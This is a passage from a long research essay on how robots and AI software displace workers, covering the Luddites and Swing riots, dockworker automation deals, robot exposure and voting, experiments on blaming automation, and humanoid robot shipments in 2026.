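Someone who thinks robots would displace people with fewer options can accept the case of the clerks and still argue that physical workers would be worse off, because by the time robots arrive, software will have taken the desk jobs they might have moved to. But few truck drivers in their fifties would have become paralegals anyway, so losing that option would do them little direct harm.

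The reply is stronger for their children, and for how other people react to the same shock. Many young women went into secretarial work after the dial telephone arrived, and many young Germans went to university after factory robots did, but both paths led towards work that software AI can now do. Displaced office workers will also look for other jobs, probably including the physical jobs that are left.

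Hands-on jobs look secure for now. In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics sorted occupations into four levels of exposure to AI, and *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the bureau projects growing demand for electricians, home care aides and cooks up to 2035. But these jobs could not easily absorb large numbers of displaced office workers. If one in ten of the 17.4 million office and administrative workers tried to move into construction, the construction workforce would have to grow by more than a quarter to take them all. Electricians also need years of training. Manning and Aguirre give the example of displaced clerks moving into child care, which software barely affects. Enough new applicants could hold down pay there and make existing child carers more vulnerable than their low exposure suggests. Research that Manning and Aguirre cite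 also found that displaced people who move to less skilled work never catch up with what they would have earned.

The order in which the two technologies arrive therefore changes who has options. If robots had come first, a displaced packer could have looked for service work without competing against former clerks, and the packer's daughter could still have trained for an office job. If software comes first, the clerk can turn to physical work, but a packer later displaced by a robot has to compete with the clerks who have already moved. Some of those clerks would then lose a second job. A secretary might become a packer because packing is easy to get into, but it is also one of the few kinds of work in which robots were already cost-competitive in 2026. By the second job loss, the secretary would be older and would probably have spent any savings, and age and savings are two of the four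 components of adaptive capacity.

Most of the evidence points to software coming first, and the length of the gap matters as much as the order. At the slow pace that Anthropic projects for robots, a clerk who became a driver at 45 could expect to stay in that job until retirement. *The AI industrial explosion*, a series of essays on the web forum LessWrong, argues for a much shorter gap. On this view, an AGI capable of remote work could probably also operate robots and work out which machines to build, and factories could then make them in large numbers within a few years. People who had retrained for physical work would have barely started in it by then. This argument depends on an AGI that does not yet exist, and on skill at software tasks carrying over to the control of hands and legs, which Moravec's paradox gives reason to doubt.

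Even with a long gap, some work might remain beyond both technologies. Anthropic estimates that about 80% of job tasks, measured by working time, are exposed to robots or language models. The remaining fifth mostly depends heavily on dealing with people or needs physical skills that robots lack, such as much of nursing. Manning and Aguirre's scores come mainly from studies of people who lost jobs while similar employers nearby were still hiring. If software and robots affected many occupations within a few years of each other, the number of vacancies in that fifth would matter more than a worker's age, skills or savings.

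## When have workers attacked machines, and when have they let them pass?

Workers with few alternatives do not always revolt against the machines that displace them. Clark thinks they accepted earlier machines because these "stayed in the background", and workers have accepted machines for most of the past century. But between 1811 and 1832, English workers attacked more than two thousand knitting frames, looms and threshing machines, none of which looked human.

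### The Luddites

The attacks of 1811 began in the stocking trade around Nottingham. Knitters worked at frames, hand-operated machines that England had used for about two centuries, and many rented theirs from the hosiers who employed them. Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* describes how knitters in the village of Arnold broke into workshops that winter, removed a small part from each frame and left the parts in local churches as leverage. They wanted fair rates, payment in cash rather than goods, and an end to hiring people who had not served an apprenticeship. They also objected to hosiers using wide frames to make cheap, inferior stockings. The hosiers did not give way, and on the night of 11 March knitters destroyed about 60 frames. That November a group attacked a hosier's house at Bulwell. One attacker was shot dead, but the rest got inside and smashed every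 wide frame, leaving the standard ones untouched.

The attackers called themselves followers of Ned Ludd, a legendary frame-breaker. By early 1812 the movement had spread to Yorkshire, where skilled cloth finishers broke the shearing frames that did their work, and to Lancashire and Cheshire, where crowds attacked power looms. Nottingham's stocking knitters smashed about a thousand machines in a year, according to the Victorian Web.

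Textile workers had tried legal means before they attacked machines. In 1809 Parliament repealed the ban on hiring untrained workers in the woollen trades, and a petition said to carry more than 130,000 signatures failed to change its mind. Trade then slumped and food prices soared.

Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, calls much of this machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters scattered across dozens of villages found it hard to organise a strike, but strike-breakers could not use a broken frame. Hobsbawm thinks the Nottingham attacks were not aimed at new machinery. The Bulwell attackers' choice of targets, though, suggests that they did object to one new kind of frame but not to machines in general.

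The state treated the movement as a rebellion. Parliament raised the maximum penalty for frame-breaking from 14 years' exile in a penal colony to death. The government deployed 12,000 troops, more than Wellington took to Spain and Portugal in 1808. The authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813, according to The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*. Organised attacks in the textile trades then died away, though isolated ones continued until 1816.

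In earlier disputes, the machine itself did little to determine how workers responded. Some Yorkshire workers at first opposed the scribbling engine, which prepared wool for spinning, but they soon accepted it because scribbling was only one of several tasks they did. Workers in Wiltshire and Somerset who did nothing but scribbling fought it for longer. Around Blackburn, crowds burned the first spinning jennies in the late 1760s, but tolerated them once the growing cotton industry had work for the people the jennies displaced. A decade later, Lancashire rioters spared jennies with 24 spindles or fewer and destroyed the larger ones, which only factories could use.

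### Captain Swing

Farm labourers once spent the winter threshing, or separating grain from its husk, by hand, and earned up to half of their income in those months from it. A horse-driven threshing machine let one worker do the work of five, and a water-driven one the work of ten. In August 1830, labourers in Kent began to break these machines. Over the next two years there were more than 3,000 riots, arson attacks and other disturbances across 45 counties, many accompanied by threatening letters from a fictitious "Captain Swing".

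In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the unrest. Nobody had counted the machines at the time, so they searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for advertisements that mentioned one, usually for farm sales or from manufacturers listing their customers. They added machines recorded in official farming surveys, then matched the results with riot records for 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without.

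That gap could understate the machines' effect, because farmers who feared a riot might have avoided buying a machine, or overstate it, because something else might have encouraged both machines and riots. The records also missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had a machine mentioned in earlier advertisements.

Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrument, as Acemoglu and Restrepo used European robots. Wheat was the only grain worth threshing by machine, and it was hard to grow on heavy British clay. Parishes that were entirely clay had about half as many recorded machines and about half as many riots as parishes with no clay. Soil should affect riots only through the machines, and clay parishes were similar to the rest in poor relief, population density and earlier unrest. On this evidence, one extra machine in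 a parish caused 6.4 to 6.6 more riots there.

This figure is too large to take literally, since the average parish had 0.3 riots. Most of the excess probably comes from machines missing from the records. If the records include about one machine in nine everywhere, as they do in the parishes where rioters attacked machines, each recorded machine represents about nine real ones, and the effect of a real machine was closer to 0.7 riots, which is still large.

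Caprettini and Voth also tested whether other work nearby made a difference by splitting the parishes into halves by distance from England's 15 main manufacturing centres. In the more distant half, each recorded machine was associated with about three times as many extra riots as in the nearer half. The link between machines and riots was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which labourers had often kept a cow or a few sheep. People who could move to a factory town or live partly off the commons had less reason to riot.

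This is the best historical test of the options premise, and it supports the idea behind it because the same machine caused more trouble where workers had fewer alternatives. It is weaker than the main result because the soil method does not work well in half the sample. These comparisons are therefore simple correlations, which Caprettini and Voth call "suggestive". Parishes near factory towns may have differed in other ways, such as higher farm wages. The test also compares labourers with one another, not people displaced by different technologies. It does not depend on the machine being visible, and a lack of other work might make a displaced office clerk just as angry.

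Workers with few alternatives did not always attack machines that threatened their jobs. In West Sussex, labourers attacked threshing machines in 1830, nearly 40 years after the first one in the area had started work. By then they had also been through bad weather and a poor harvest, and had heard news of revolutions in France and Belgium. In the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), Voth compares the unrest to a wildfire, saying that someone will always throw a match, but "the forest has to be dry".

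The rioters also had sympathisers. Some farmers left their machines outside for the crowd to break, and so many magistrates advised farmers to stop using the machines that the Home Secretary rebuked them. The courts were harsher, and Griffin reports that 19 people were executed and 505 transported. Yet the labourers achieved more than the Luddites had, because in many districts threshing machines did not come back into general use until the early 1840s. The working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* also reports that new technology and patents spread more slowly for decades in the areas that rioted, but the published abstract does not include this finding.

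### The dockworkers' bargain

Unlike the threshers, dockworkers on the American West Coast had work rules they could sell. Their union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), had won rules that slowed the work, such as a customary eight men in the hold of a ship. By 1957 its leaders could see that ports were losing cargo to trucks and railways and that new methods were inevitable, so they decided to let the employers buy out the rules.

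The *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) gave the Pacific Maritime Association (PMA), which represents the employers, the right to use labour-saving machines and to stop hiring "unnecessary men". In return, the PMA put $29 million into a fund over five and a half years, including $1.5 million already set aside. The fund paid for early retirement and guaranteed a weekly income to workers whose hours fell because of the new methods, but not because of a drop in trade. If the union broke the agreement by stopping work, the employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day.

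Keesling (1979), in *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*, reports that the minimum number of men in the hold then fell from eight to four, and that by 1977 dockworkers moved 5.6 times as much cargo per hour as in 1960 and worked half as many hours in total. Total pay rose from $98 million to $187 million, roughly in line with inflation, so real pay per hour nearly doubled.

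Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director, concluded in 1979 that membership had fallen but "no one has been laid off", in a passage quoted by Air Freight News. The people who lost out were mostly those the ports never hired, as in German car plants, where existing workers kept their jobs but newcomers found fewer openings. The guarantees covered only "fully registered" workers, so others in the trade had less protection.

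The employers saved much more than they paid. Keesling estimates that they saved about $4.1 billion in labour costs by 1977, while they paid about $62 million into the fund under the first two contracts. The estimate assumes that without the agreement the ports would have handled all the extra cargo at the 1960 pace, which is unlikely, but even a tenth of that saving would have covered the payments several times over. The peace lasted until 1971, when the union began a 134-day strike, partly over who would handle shipping containers and whether members would have guaranteed work.

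Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts belong to a separate union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA). In October 2024 about 45,000 of them struck for three days over pay and automation, some with signs that read "Machines don't feed families" (Reuters, *US Port Strike Throws Spotlight on Big Union Foe*, 2024). One of the union's complaints was about a gate in Mobile, Alabama, that scans trucks and lets them through without a union member. The operator said the gate had been there since 2008. The gate doesn't look like a human worker, and it mostly reads and checks information, which makes it closer to office software than to a robot dockworker.

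Wiseman (2025), in *U.S. dockworkers approve a 6-year contract that will avoid a strike*, reports that the settlement will raise top hourly pay from $39 to $63 over six years. Ports may introduce more technology but must hire new workers when they do, and they may not automate fully. Nearly 99% of members who voted approved the contract. The union said Donald Trump's support before he took office helped it win. The dockworkers again accepted some machines in return for higher pay, but this time they kept a limit on automation.

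Rotterdam opened the world's first automated container terminal in 1993. Niek Stam, secretary of the dockworkers' union there, says "Nobody can be sacked because of automation." But the union now wants earlier retirement, because machines have taken over many of the lighter jobs that older members could do.

### Machines that spread quietly

Factory robots met much less opposition. In 1961 the first, a one-armed machine called Unimate, started work at a General Motors plant in New Jersey, where it pulled hot metal parts from a press. It had neither face nor legs (Alexander, 2026, *Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined*). Its job was also unpleasant and dangerous, and the car industry was growing. The car workers' union had agreed in 1950 to accept new technology in exchange for regular pay rises.

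In 1972, workers struck for about three weeks at General Motors' plant in Lordstown, Ohio, where robots did much of the welding. They objected mainly to job cuts and the speed of the assembly line, not to the robots themselves. Later robots displaced far more people in American car towns, and those workers did not smash the machines either.

Lifts that passengers could operate themselves existed by about 1900, but for decades many people did not trust them and large buildings employed operators. When New York's lift operators struck in 1945, they brought much of the city's business to a halt and gave building owners a strong reason to replace them. The operators disappeared over the following decades. James Bessen found that of about 270 occupations in the 1950 American census, lift operator was the only one that automation had eliminated.

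Cash machines spread from the late 1960s, and bank tellers hardly resisted. By 2010 the United States had about 400,000 of them but also slightly more tellers than in 1980, because branches had become cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. Teller numbers have fallen since, largely because customers moved to banking by computer and phone.

### Did the quiet machines stay in the background?

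Clark's explanation fits factory robots, which most people never saw, but not some other machines. Workers destroyed stocking frames in village workshops and threshing machines in barns, though these were also out of public sight. Lifts and cash machines were in full public view, and people used them peacefully.

Clark could answer that none of these machines imitated a person. That is true, so the most distinctive part of the argument cannot be tested against history. There is no earlier case of humanlike machines replacing workers on a large scale, and Alexander notes that Honda retired its walking robot ASIMO in 2022 without ever putting it to work. Clark is also right that dignity matters, but a machine evidently did not have to look human to humiliate people. Threshing had been men's winter work, and farmers often gave the job of feeding the new machines to women and children at lower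 pay. One of the Kent labourers shouted "Kill Her!" while the gang broke a machine, which Griffin connects with this loss of standing.

Economic growth explains more about when workers attacked machines. Hobsbawm observes that employers usually introduced machines in good times, when workers could find other jobs, and that by the next slump the new workforce was already in place. The main waves of machine-breaking came in the bad years of 1811, 1816, 1826 and 1830. The cotton trade absorbed people displaced by the jenny, and banks kept hiring tellers.

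Unions seem to have affected how people resisted more than whether they did. The dockworkers were far better organised than the farm labourers and still fought automation for decades, but they could stop a port without breaking anything, and employers had good reason to pay them. A farm labourer in 1830 had no union, no vote and nothing to bargain with. Frey (2019), in *The robot revolution is here*, argues that people who lose out to machines today can vote instead of resorting to "sticks and stones".

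American factory towns are the hardest case for all these explanations. Manufacturing employment fell from about 19.6 million in 1979 to 11.5 million in 2010, trade and robots both contributed, and many of the people affected had few alternatives. Yet there was no wave of machine-breaking like the Captain Swing riots. Voth points to scale and welfare. Few new technologies threaten more than a few per cent of all workers. The dial telephone, for example, threatened operators, whereas threshing had employed much of the rural workforce every winter. Displaced Americans also had unemployment insurance, pensions and disability payments, an income that farm labourers could not count on. Or they may have blamed something other than the machines.

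In the violent cases, a machine threatened the main income of many people in one place during hard times, when other work was scarce and petitions or complaints had failed. In the peaceful cases, the industry was usually growing, employers shared some of the gains, or jobs disappeared slowly enough for people to retire or leave. These conditions often occur together, so we can't tell from a handful of cases which of them matters most. Only the Swing study compares thousands of places that differed in their exposure to the same machine, and it covers a country where few working people could vote.

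The known cases are also a biased sample. Griffin notes that archives rarely recorded threats and grumbling, so many machines that seem to have spread quietly may have met unrecorded resistance. And historians write more about riots than about their absence. Counting the famous cases therefore cannot show how often a new machine leads to revolt.

Protest is easier when there is a physical machine to attack. The frames were spread around the villages, so a group could smash one and escape in the dark. Yet people without a convenient machine have found other targets. In 1802 Wiltshire cloth workers attacked the mills, but they also burned their employers' barns and haystacks and cut down their trees. A robot on a pavement is easier to reach than a program running in a distant data centre, but whether people attack it depends on whom or what they blame for their losses.

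## Do people who lose ground to machines blame the machines?

American factory workers who lost jobs to robots did not smash the machines, but studies in the United States and Europe have found that robots affected election results. Places that added more robots moved towards candidates who promised to restrict trade and immigration and said little about robots.

### Robots and votes

In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) tested whether robots helped Donald Trump win the 2016 presidential election. They measured exposure to robots much as Acemoglu and Restrepo did, but for robots added between 2011 and 2015. They compared the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016 across 3,108 counties.

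That share rose by 5.9 percentage points in the average county. In the raw data, one more robot per thousand workers was associated with a further gain of 2.0 points. This fell to 0.5 points after Frey and colleagues controlled for education, race, unemployment, manufacturing, Chinese imports and differences between states. Their preferred estimate, which uses each area's 1980 mix of industries as an instrument, is 1.3 points. By that estimate, a county at the 75th percentile of robot exposure swung about 0.9 points further to Trump than one at the 25th percentile.

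Such a small shift could matter because the election was so close. Frey and colleagues calculate that Clinton would have won Michigan if exposure to robots had grown 10% less, and the presidency if it had grown 95% less. The second result depends on Clinton winning Pennsylvania by 0.01% of the vote, so an estimate a few per cent lower would leave Trump as president. With the figure of 0.5 from the simpler method, only Michigan switches to Clinton.

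The timing is another reason for doubt. Employment in robot-heavy areas was growing by then, probably because the car industry was recovering. Frey and colleagues controlled for manufacturing in general but not for carmaking, so their estimate may partly measure how people in car towns felt about Trump, or about jobs lost long before. However, the result held when they dropped the most exposed counties.

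The European evidence covers more elections. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *We Were The Robots*, studied 83 legislative elections in 14 western European countries between the early 1990s and 2016. They measured each region's exposure to robots in the same way and used robot adoption in the other countries as an instrument for it. Nationalist and radical-right parties did better where exposure had risen more in the two years before an election.

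Regional results can't show which people changed their votes, so Anelli and colleagues also scored individuals. A person's current job would be a misleading guide, because a man who lost his place in a car plant and now cleans a restaurant would appear safe from automation. They used the jobs that similar people held in the early 1990s instead:

exposure = growth in the country's robots × sum over occupations of (chance that someone of this age, sex, education and region would have held the occupation × how easily machines could do it)

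A man who left school early and lives in a car-making region would score high whatever his current job. Among about 100,000 people in the European Social Survey, those with higher scores were substantially more likely to vote for the radical right. They also felt worse off, were less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and were less confident that they could influence politics. In a later version of the work, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) found that the link with radical-right support remained after they accounted for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, traditional values and globalisation.

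The individual scores, however, do not separate robots from software. Growth in robots is the same for everyone in a country at a given election, and the estimates of how easily machines could do a job also cover computer programs, so a bookkeeper can score as high as a welder. The regional results are better evidence about robots in particular.

Exposed workers tend to want more redistribution, but left-wing parties did not gain support among them overall, and the mainstream left may have lost votes. However, Inkstick Media's *Italian job part II* (2022), a newsletter summary of the team's research, reports an effect on support for the radical left, about a third as strong as the effect on the right.

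The Institute for the Future of Work, summarising research by Im and colleagues, reports that the radical right mainly won over people who were just about managing and feared becoming worse off, while those already in hardship were more apathetic. If the same holds for future robots, the workers with the fewest options may cause less political trouble than better-off workers who see what happens to them.

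### Why the anger went elsewhere

Trump barely mentioned technology in 2016. He promised to bring back mining and factory jobs, many of which machines had taken over long before. Frey and colleagues doubt that many voters noticed this implied limits on automation. Some of Europe's radical right did propose taxing firms that adopt robots, according to Anelli and colleagues, but these parties campaigned mainly on trade, immigration and the nation.

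One explanation is that people blame the wrong cause for their losses. Gallego and Kurer (2022), who reviewed research on technology and politics, think voters may not grasp how much each cause contributes to economic change. The 2016 American National Election Studies, a large survey of voters, gives this idea some support. Workers in occupations at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want tighter limits on immigration, even after accounting for education, party, nationalism and ethnic prejudice.

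The pattern was at least as strong among people whose work hardly competes with imports, such as restaurant servers. That makes it hard to explain as a sensible reaction to imports threatening the same jobs that machines did. However, the risk scores are forecasts, and a survey taken once cannot show that anxiety about automation came before hostility to trade.

People rarely complain about machines unprompted, but they are much more likely to name them when a pollster lists them. In the same survey, three of 3,650 answers to an open question about the country's most important problem mentioned automation or technology. Frey and colleagues cite a 2014 poll of working-age Americans without jobs, in which 35% said that technology replacing jobs was a reason they were not working and 32% said the same of jobs going overseas. In a 2017 poll, 58% wanted limits on how many jobs businesses could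 give to machines, even if the machines were better and cheaper.

Many Americans therefore already held machines partly responsible, but few politicians campaigned on the issue. A politician who blames imports or immigrants can promise a tariff or a wall. It is harder to win support for slowing down technology, because people enjoy using it. In 2011 only about 7% of Americans said that more emphasis on technology would be a bad thing. On this account, voters may have understood the role of machines and still chosen the most radical candidate available, since nobody on the ballot was offering to restrict robots.

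If voters are confused about what happened to their jobs, they would have to find out before they could turn against machines, but if they already resent machines, they only need a candidate to vote for.

Politicians may also prefer foreign targets because those targets are people. Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc, in *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects*, argue that voters care about which groups gain and lose. Foreign workers visibly gain jobs when a factory moves abroad, whereas no rival group of workers gains them when a robot takes over the work.

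Weaker unions probably contributed too. Unions once connected factory workers with left-wing parties, and Stanig told PsyPost (*Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*) that their decline may partly explain why the reaction was right-wing. In a separate paper on 15 western European countries, Anelli and colleagues found that union membership fell in regions more exposed to robots because jobs moved from unionised industries to others. Robots may thus have weakened the organisations most able to bargain over them in the way the dockworkers' unions did.

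### The same factory closes for different reasons

Election results reflect many causes at once, but an experiment can vary one at a time. In *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, Di Tella and Rodrik (2020) gave Americans an invented news story about a garment plant in Creekstown whose closure threatened 900 jobs. The reason for the closure varied between versions, but the consequences for workers stayed the same. A control group instead read about the plant's plans for the year, with no job losses. The 5,685 participants then chose whether the federal government should do nothing, give financial help to workers who lost their jobs, or restrict garment imports.

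The table gives the percentage who chose to restrict imports, after adjustment for personal characteristics.

| Reason for the closure | Everyone | Clinton supporters | Trump supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No closure (control) | 9% | 7% | 17% |
| Automation and other new technology | 14% | 8% | 25% |
| Fall in demand | 15% | 9% | 29% |
| Bad management | 10% | 5% | 22% |
| Production moves to France | 23% | 14% | 45% |
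| Production moves to Cambodia | 29% | 16% | 56% |

Job losses to automation led to much weaker demand for protection than identical losses to foreign workers. But Di Tella and Rodrik measured which policies people wanted, not how much sympathy they felt. Financial help was the most popular choice in the control group, at about 70%, and support for it rose slightly when technology caused the losses and fell when production moved abroad. Participants may have felt just as sorry for workers replaced by machines as for those replaced by foreign workers, and thought financial help was the right response.

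The automation story also increased support for import limits, by five points overall and eight among Trump supporters. This looks like misattributed blame on a small scale, since a tariff does not remove a machine, but the questionnaire had no option to tax or restrict the machines. Respondents who wanted to save the plant, not just compensate its workers, could only choose import limits. The experiment shows that automation increases support for protectionism less than trade does, but not how many people would have chosen to tax or restrict the machines if they could.

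Mutz (2021), in *(Mis)Attributing the Causes of American Job Loss*, reports two experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, that varied whether people attributed job losses to trade or to automation. The attribution affected their support for international trade, how strongly they felt about the losses, and whether they believed tariffs could bring the jobs back. Attributing even a single lost job to trade strengthened white Americans' sense of national superiority.

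People usually learn the cause of a closure from news reports, which differ in what they emphasise. In *Framing Layoffs*, Brutger and Guisinger (2021) looked at coverage of plant closures that General Motors announced during Trump's first term. Local papers gave more space to the workers and their unions, while the financial press focused on the company's savings and government policy. Political outlets contrasted the closures with Trump's promises to save jobs.

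### Telling people about automation

In three experiments, published as "No Rage Against the Machines", Baobao Zhang, then a political scientist at MIT, tested whether people would blame foreigners less if they knew more about automation. Participants who learned that automation was by far the greater risk to jobs still opposed immigration and trade, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). They also didn't become more supportive of policies to prepare workers for new technology, as Zhang explains in the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019).

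Zhang's results count against the idea that people simply lack information. They are less informative about whether people could become angry with machines, because a short text about the future of work is a weak stimulus and opinions on immigration are usually old and firmly held. General information about automation changed very little in Zhang's study, whereas in Mutz's, a specific reason for a specific loss changed people's feelings and their views on trade. A robot that visibly takes over a colleague's job would be much more like Mutz's stories than Zhang's statistics.

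Chatbots have made automation much more familiar since those experiments, and researchers have begun to ask whether AI will face the same backlash as globalisation. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment with 6,000 people. Participants judged invented scenarios that differed in several features at once, which let the researchers work out how much weight each feature carried. They note that both AI and globalisation could create jobs and lower prices but could also displace workers. This is the right comparison for judging whether AI could become as divisive as trade, but the study does not compare AI with robots.

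### Would people blame a humanoid?

Most voters never saw the industrial robots behind the voting results. A television crew can film the gates closing at a plant that is moving to Mexico, but there is little to film when a plant hires nobody for five years because its robots do the work. People would see a humanoid stacking supermarket shelves or a taxi without a driver. On one reading, such machines will end the misattribution by giving people an obvious target for their anger. Baccini and colleagues' argument fits this reading if people come to see humanoids as a rival group. The studies of call-centre workers and nurses suggest that some would, since a more human-looking robot made them feel less secure.

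The opposite reading is that seeing robots take jobs doesn't turn people against them. Welders watched the robot arms arrive and knew exactly which jobs had gone. Yet American car workers tended to regard new technology as a necessary evil that kept their company in business, and German unions were mostly receptive to it for the same reason. If people who worked beside robots all day did not turn against them, a shopper who walks past one has even less reason to.

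The factory evidence is a weaker test than it looks, though, because many of those who lost out, such as the young Germans whom the plants never hired, had not worked beside a robot. In the 2016 survey, people still working in heavily automated occupations were no more hostile to immigration than others and were more favourable to trade. But people who no longer had a job were more hostile to both if their old occupation had been heavily automated. Working beside a machine and being harmed by it seem to affect people's politics differently, and few people in the car towns experienced both for long.

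Humanoids could only partly change this. A cashier replaced by a robot in the same shop would know why they lost their job, but one whose shop closes because a rival with robots has cut its prices probably would not.

Even people who correctly identify the robot as the cause may blame the employer, who decides to buy it and keeps the savings. Colantone, in comments published by Bocconi University, notes that firms adopting robots tend to be dynamic and successful, which in principle creates money for redistribution. Displaced workers can also be angry that the company is prospering. In Di Tella and Rodrik's experiment, bad management was the only cause that clearly increased support for helping the workers without increasing support for tariffs, apparently because participants did not want to reward the managers. Visible robots might shift anger from immigrants to employers, a more accurate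 target, without causing an uprising against machines.

People who lose work to foreign-made robots could again blame foreign countries. In the Creekstown story, changing only the country's name, from France to Cambodia, raised support for import limits by six points. A politician who blamed foreign robots for lost jobs could appeal to anger about both automation and trade, and it would be very hard to tell whether voters were reacting to the machines or to the country that made them.

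### What would settle it

The simplest test would be to repeat the Creekstown experiment with more kinds of machine. The same 900 workers could lose their jobs to fixed robot arms, humanoids or software, and participants could choose to tax or limit the machines as well as to restrict imports. An open question about who was to blame should come first, so that the list of options does not suggest the answer. If humanoids end the misattribution, more people should blame the machines or the company in the humanoid version than in the fixed-arm version, and fewer should ask for tariffs. If the two versions produce the same answers, the misattribution probably isn't due to the machines being hard to see.

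Experiments with invented stories can't show how people react after months of seeing robots on the street. Cities will get driverless taxis at different times, as they once got dial telephones, and warehouses will automate out of public view in some of the same years. Researchers could compare places that lost jobs to driverless taxis with places that lost a similar number to warehouse automation. If the first reading is right, the places with visible machines will see more demands to restrict them and a smaller swing to parties that campaign against immigration. If the second is right, the swing will be the same in both.

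The most useful evidence would come from following the same workers before and after they lose their jobs, and asking them at each stage whom they hold responsible. The American election survey questions different people each time, so it can't show anyone's mind changing. Researchers would have to begin before politicians take up the subject, because once candidates campaign against humanoids, it would be hard to tell whether voters blame the machines because they have seen them at work or because a candidate has told them to. A simple account of a job loss can easily change people's views. Clinton supporters who read that production was moving abroad became as protectionist as Trump supporters who had read no such story.

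## How quickly could robots spread, compared with software?

The pace premise is that robots will spread fast enough to matter. Voters can't blame robots for lost jobs until there are enough robots to take a noticeable number of jobs. In late 2026, millions of industrial robots worked in factories, but only about ten thousand humanoids had gone to ordinary workplaces.

### Copying a program and building a robot

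An AI supplier can add a thousand customers without writing new code, though it needs more chips and electricity if they use the program heavily. A robot supplier has to build a thousand robots, and each buyer needs floor space, charging points, technicians and time to check that the robot can do the job in that building. Some suppliers now rent robots out, which spreads the cost over time, but the other steps remain.

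Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks forecasters underestimate how long technologies take to spread. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he accepts that an extra copy of a program costs nothing to make, but says software still usually takes 20 years or more to spread because companies are slow to change how they work. Bell Labs began the Unix operating system in 1969, its free descendant Linux appeared in 1991, and Microsoft adopted Linux only in 2012. Hardware takes longer. Brooks first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway in 1987, and Waymo now has licences for only about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. He thinks reshaping a whole economy takes more than 50 years of large-scale use.

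Driverless cars are a mixed example, since for most of those years engineers were waiting for better software, not for factories. Brooks's former company has put 55 million cleaning machines in people's homes, which shows that a cheap, simple robot can spread widely. But he makes a good point about hidden labour. Waymo employs people to answer passengers' calls and to give instructions to cars that can't handle a situation on their own, while gig workers shut doors that passengers leave open. A growing fleet needs more of these people.

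Factories have reasons to add robots gradually. A new robot arm has to fit between machines already running, and stopping the line costs money, so managers often wait until they are bringing in a new product anyway. Tesla told investors in mid-2026 that it had begun building its production line for humanoid robots in Fremont, California, only after removing the lines for two car models.

### Robots at work in late 2026

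Factories worldwide had five million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier and more than double the number seven years before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, including 354,000 in China and almost 38,500 in the United States. The federation expects 806,000 installations in 2029, which implies steady growth of about 7% a year from 2026. In 2024, 63 years after the first Unimate, North American manufacturers had 204 robots per 10,000 employees, according to federation figures in I-Connect007's *China's Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026*.

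Humanoid robot shipments are growing far faster, but from a tiny base. The market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026, 432% more than a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026). Chinese companies made about 95% of them and Chinese customers bought about 78%, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). The average price fell within a year from around $37,000 to just under $30,000.

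Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026. Smart Analytics Global estimated 19,100 (TechRepublic, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*), and Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives more than 22,000. A Chinese industry alliance claims over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026), and another Chinese industry body claims more than 40,000 (Tao and Zhang, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026). Counts differ even for single companies. IDC credits the Chinese maker Unitree with about 5,000 robots, and Counterpoint credits it with more than 7,000.

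IDC and Counterpoint agree more closely on where the humanoids went. IDC found that 69% went to research and education, performances and exhibitions, or government centres that collect data for training robots, down from 83.8% in 2025. Counterpoint estimates that more than 60% went to entertainment, data production and research, 19% to greeting or serving people, 13% to manufacturing, and 5% to warehouses and logistics. By IDC's figures, about 7,500 humanoids went to practical work in half a year, while factories installed about 300,000 industrial robots.

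Even those 7,500 include many trials. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) describes the best-known ones. Digit, a two-legged robot from the American firm Agility Robotics, has moved more than 100,000 plastic crates at a warehouse in Georgia, a small volume for a large distribution centre. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, robots from Figure AI loaded more than 90,000 metal parts over 11 months, or a few hundred per working day, before Figure retired them. Each robot did one task in one controlled area.

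### What the manufacturers plan

Tesla's plans are the largest. In autumn 2026 it started making its humanoid, Optimus, at Fremont, on a line designed for a million robots a year, and it is preparing a second line in Texas with a long-term capacity of ten million (胡 (2026), in *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors in October that it would take at least a year to reach production of 20,000 robots a week. He expects to sell the robots to other companies around the end of 2027. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that Tesla has not yet solved problems with the robot's hands, durability and AI.

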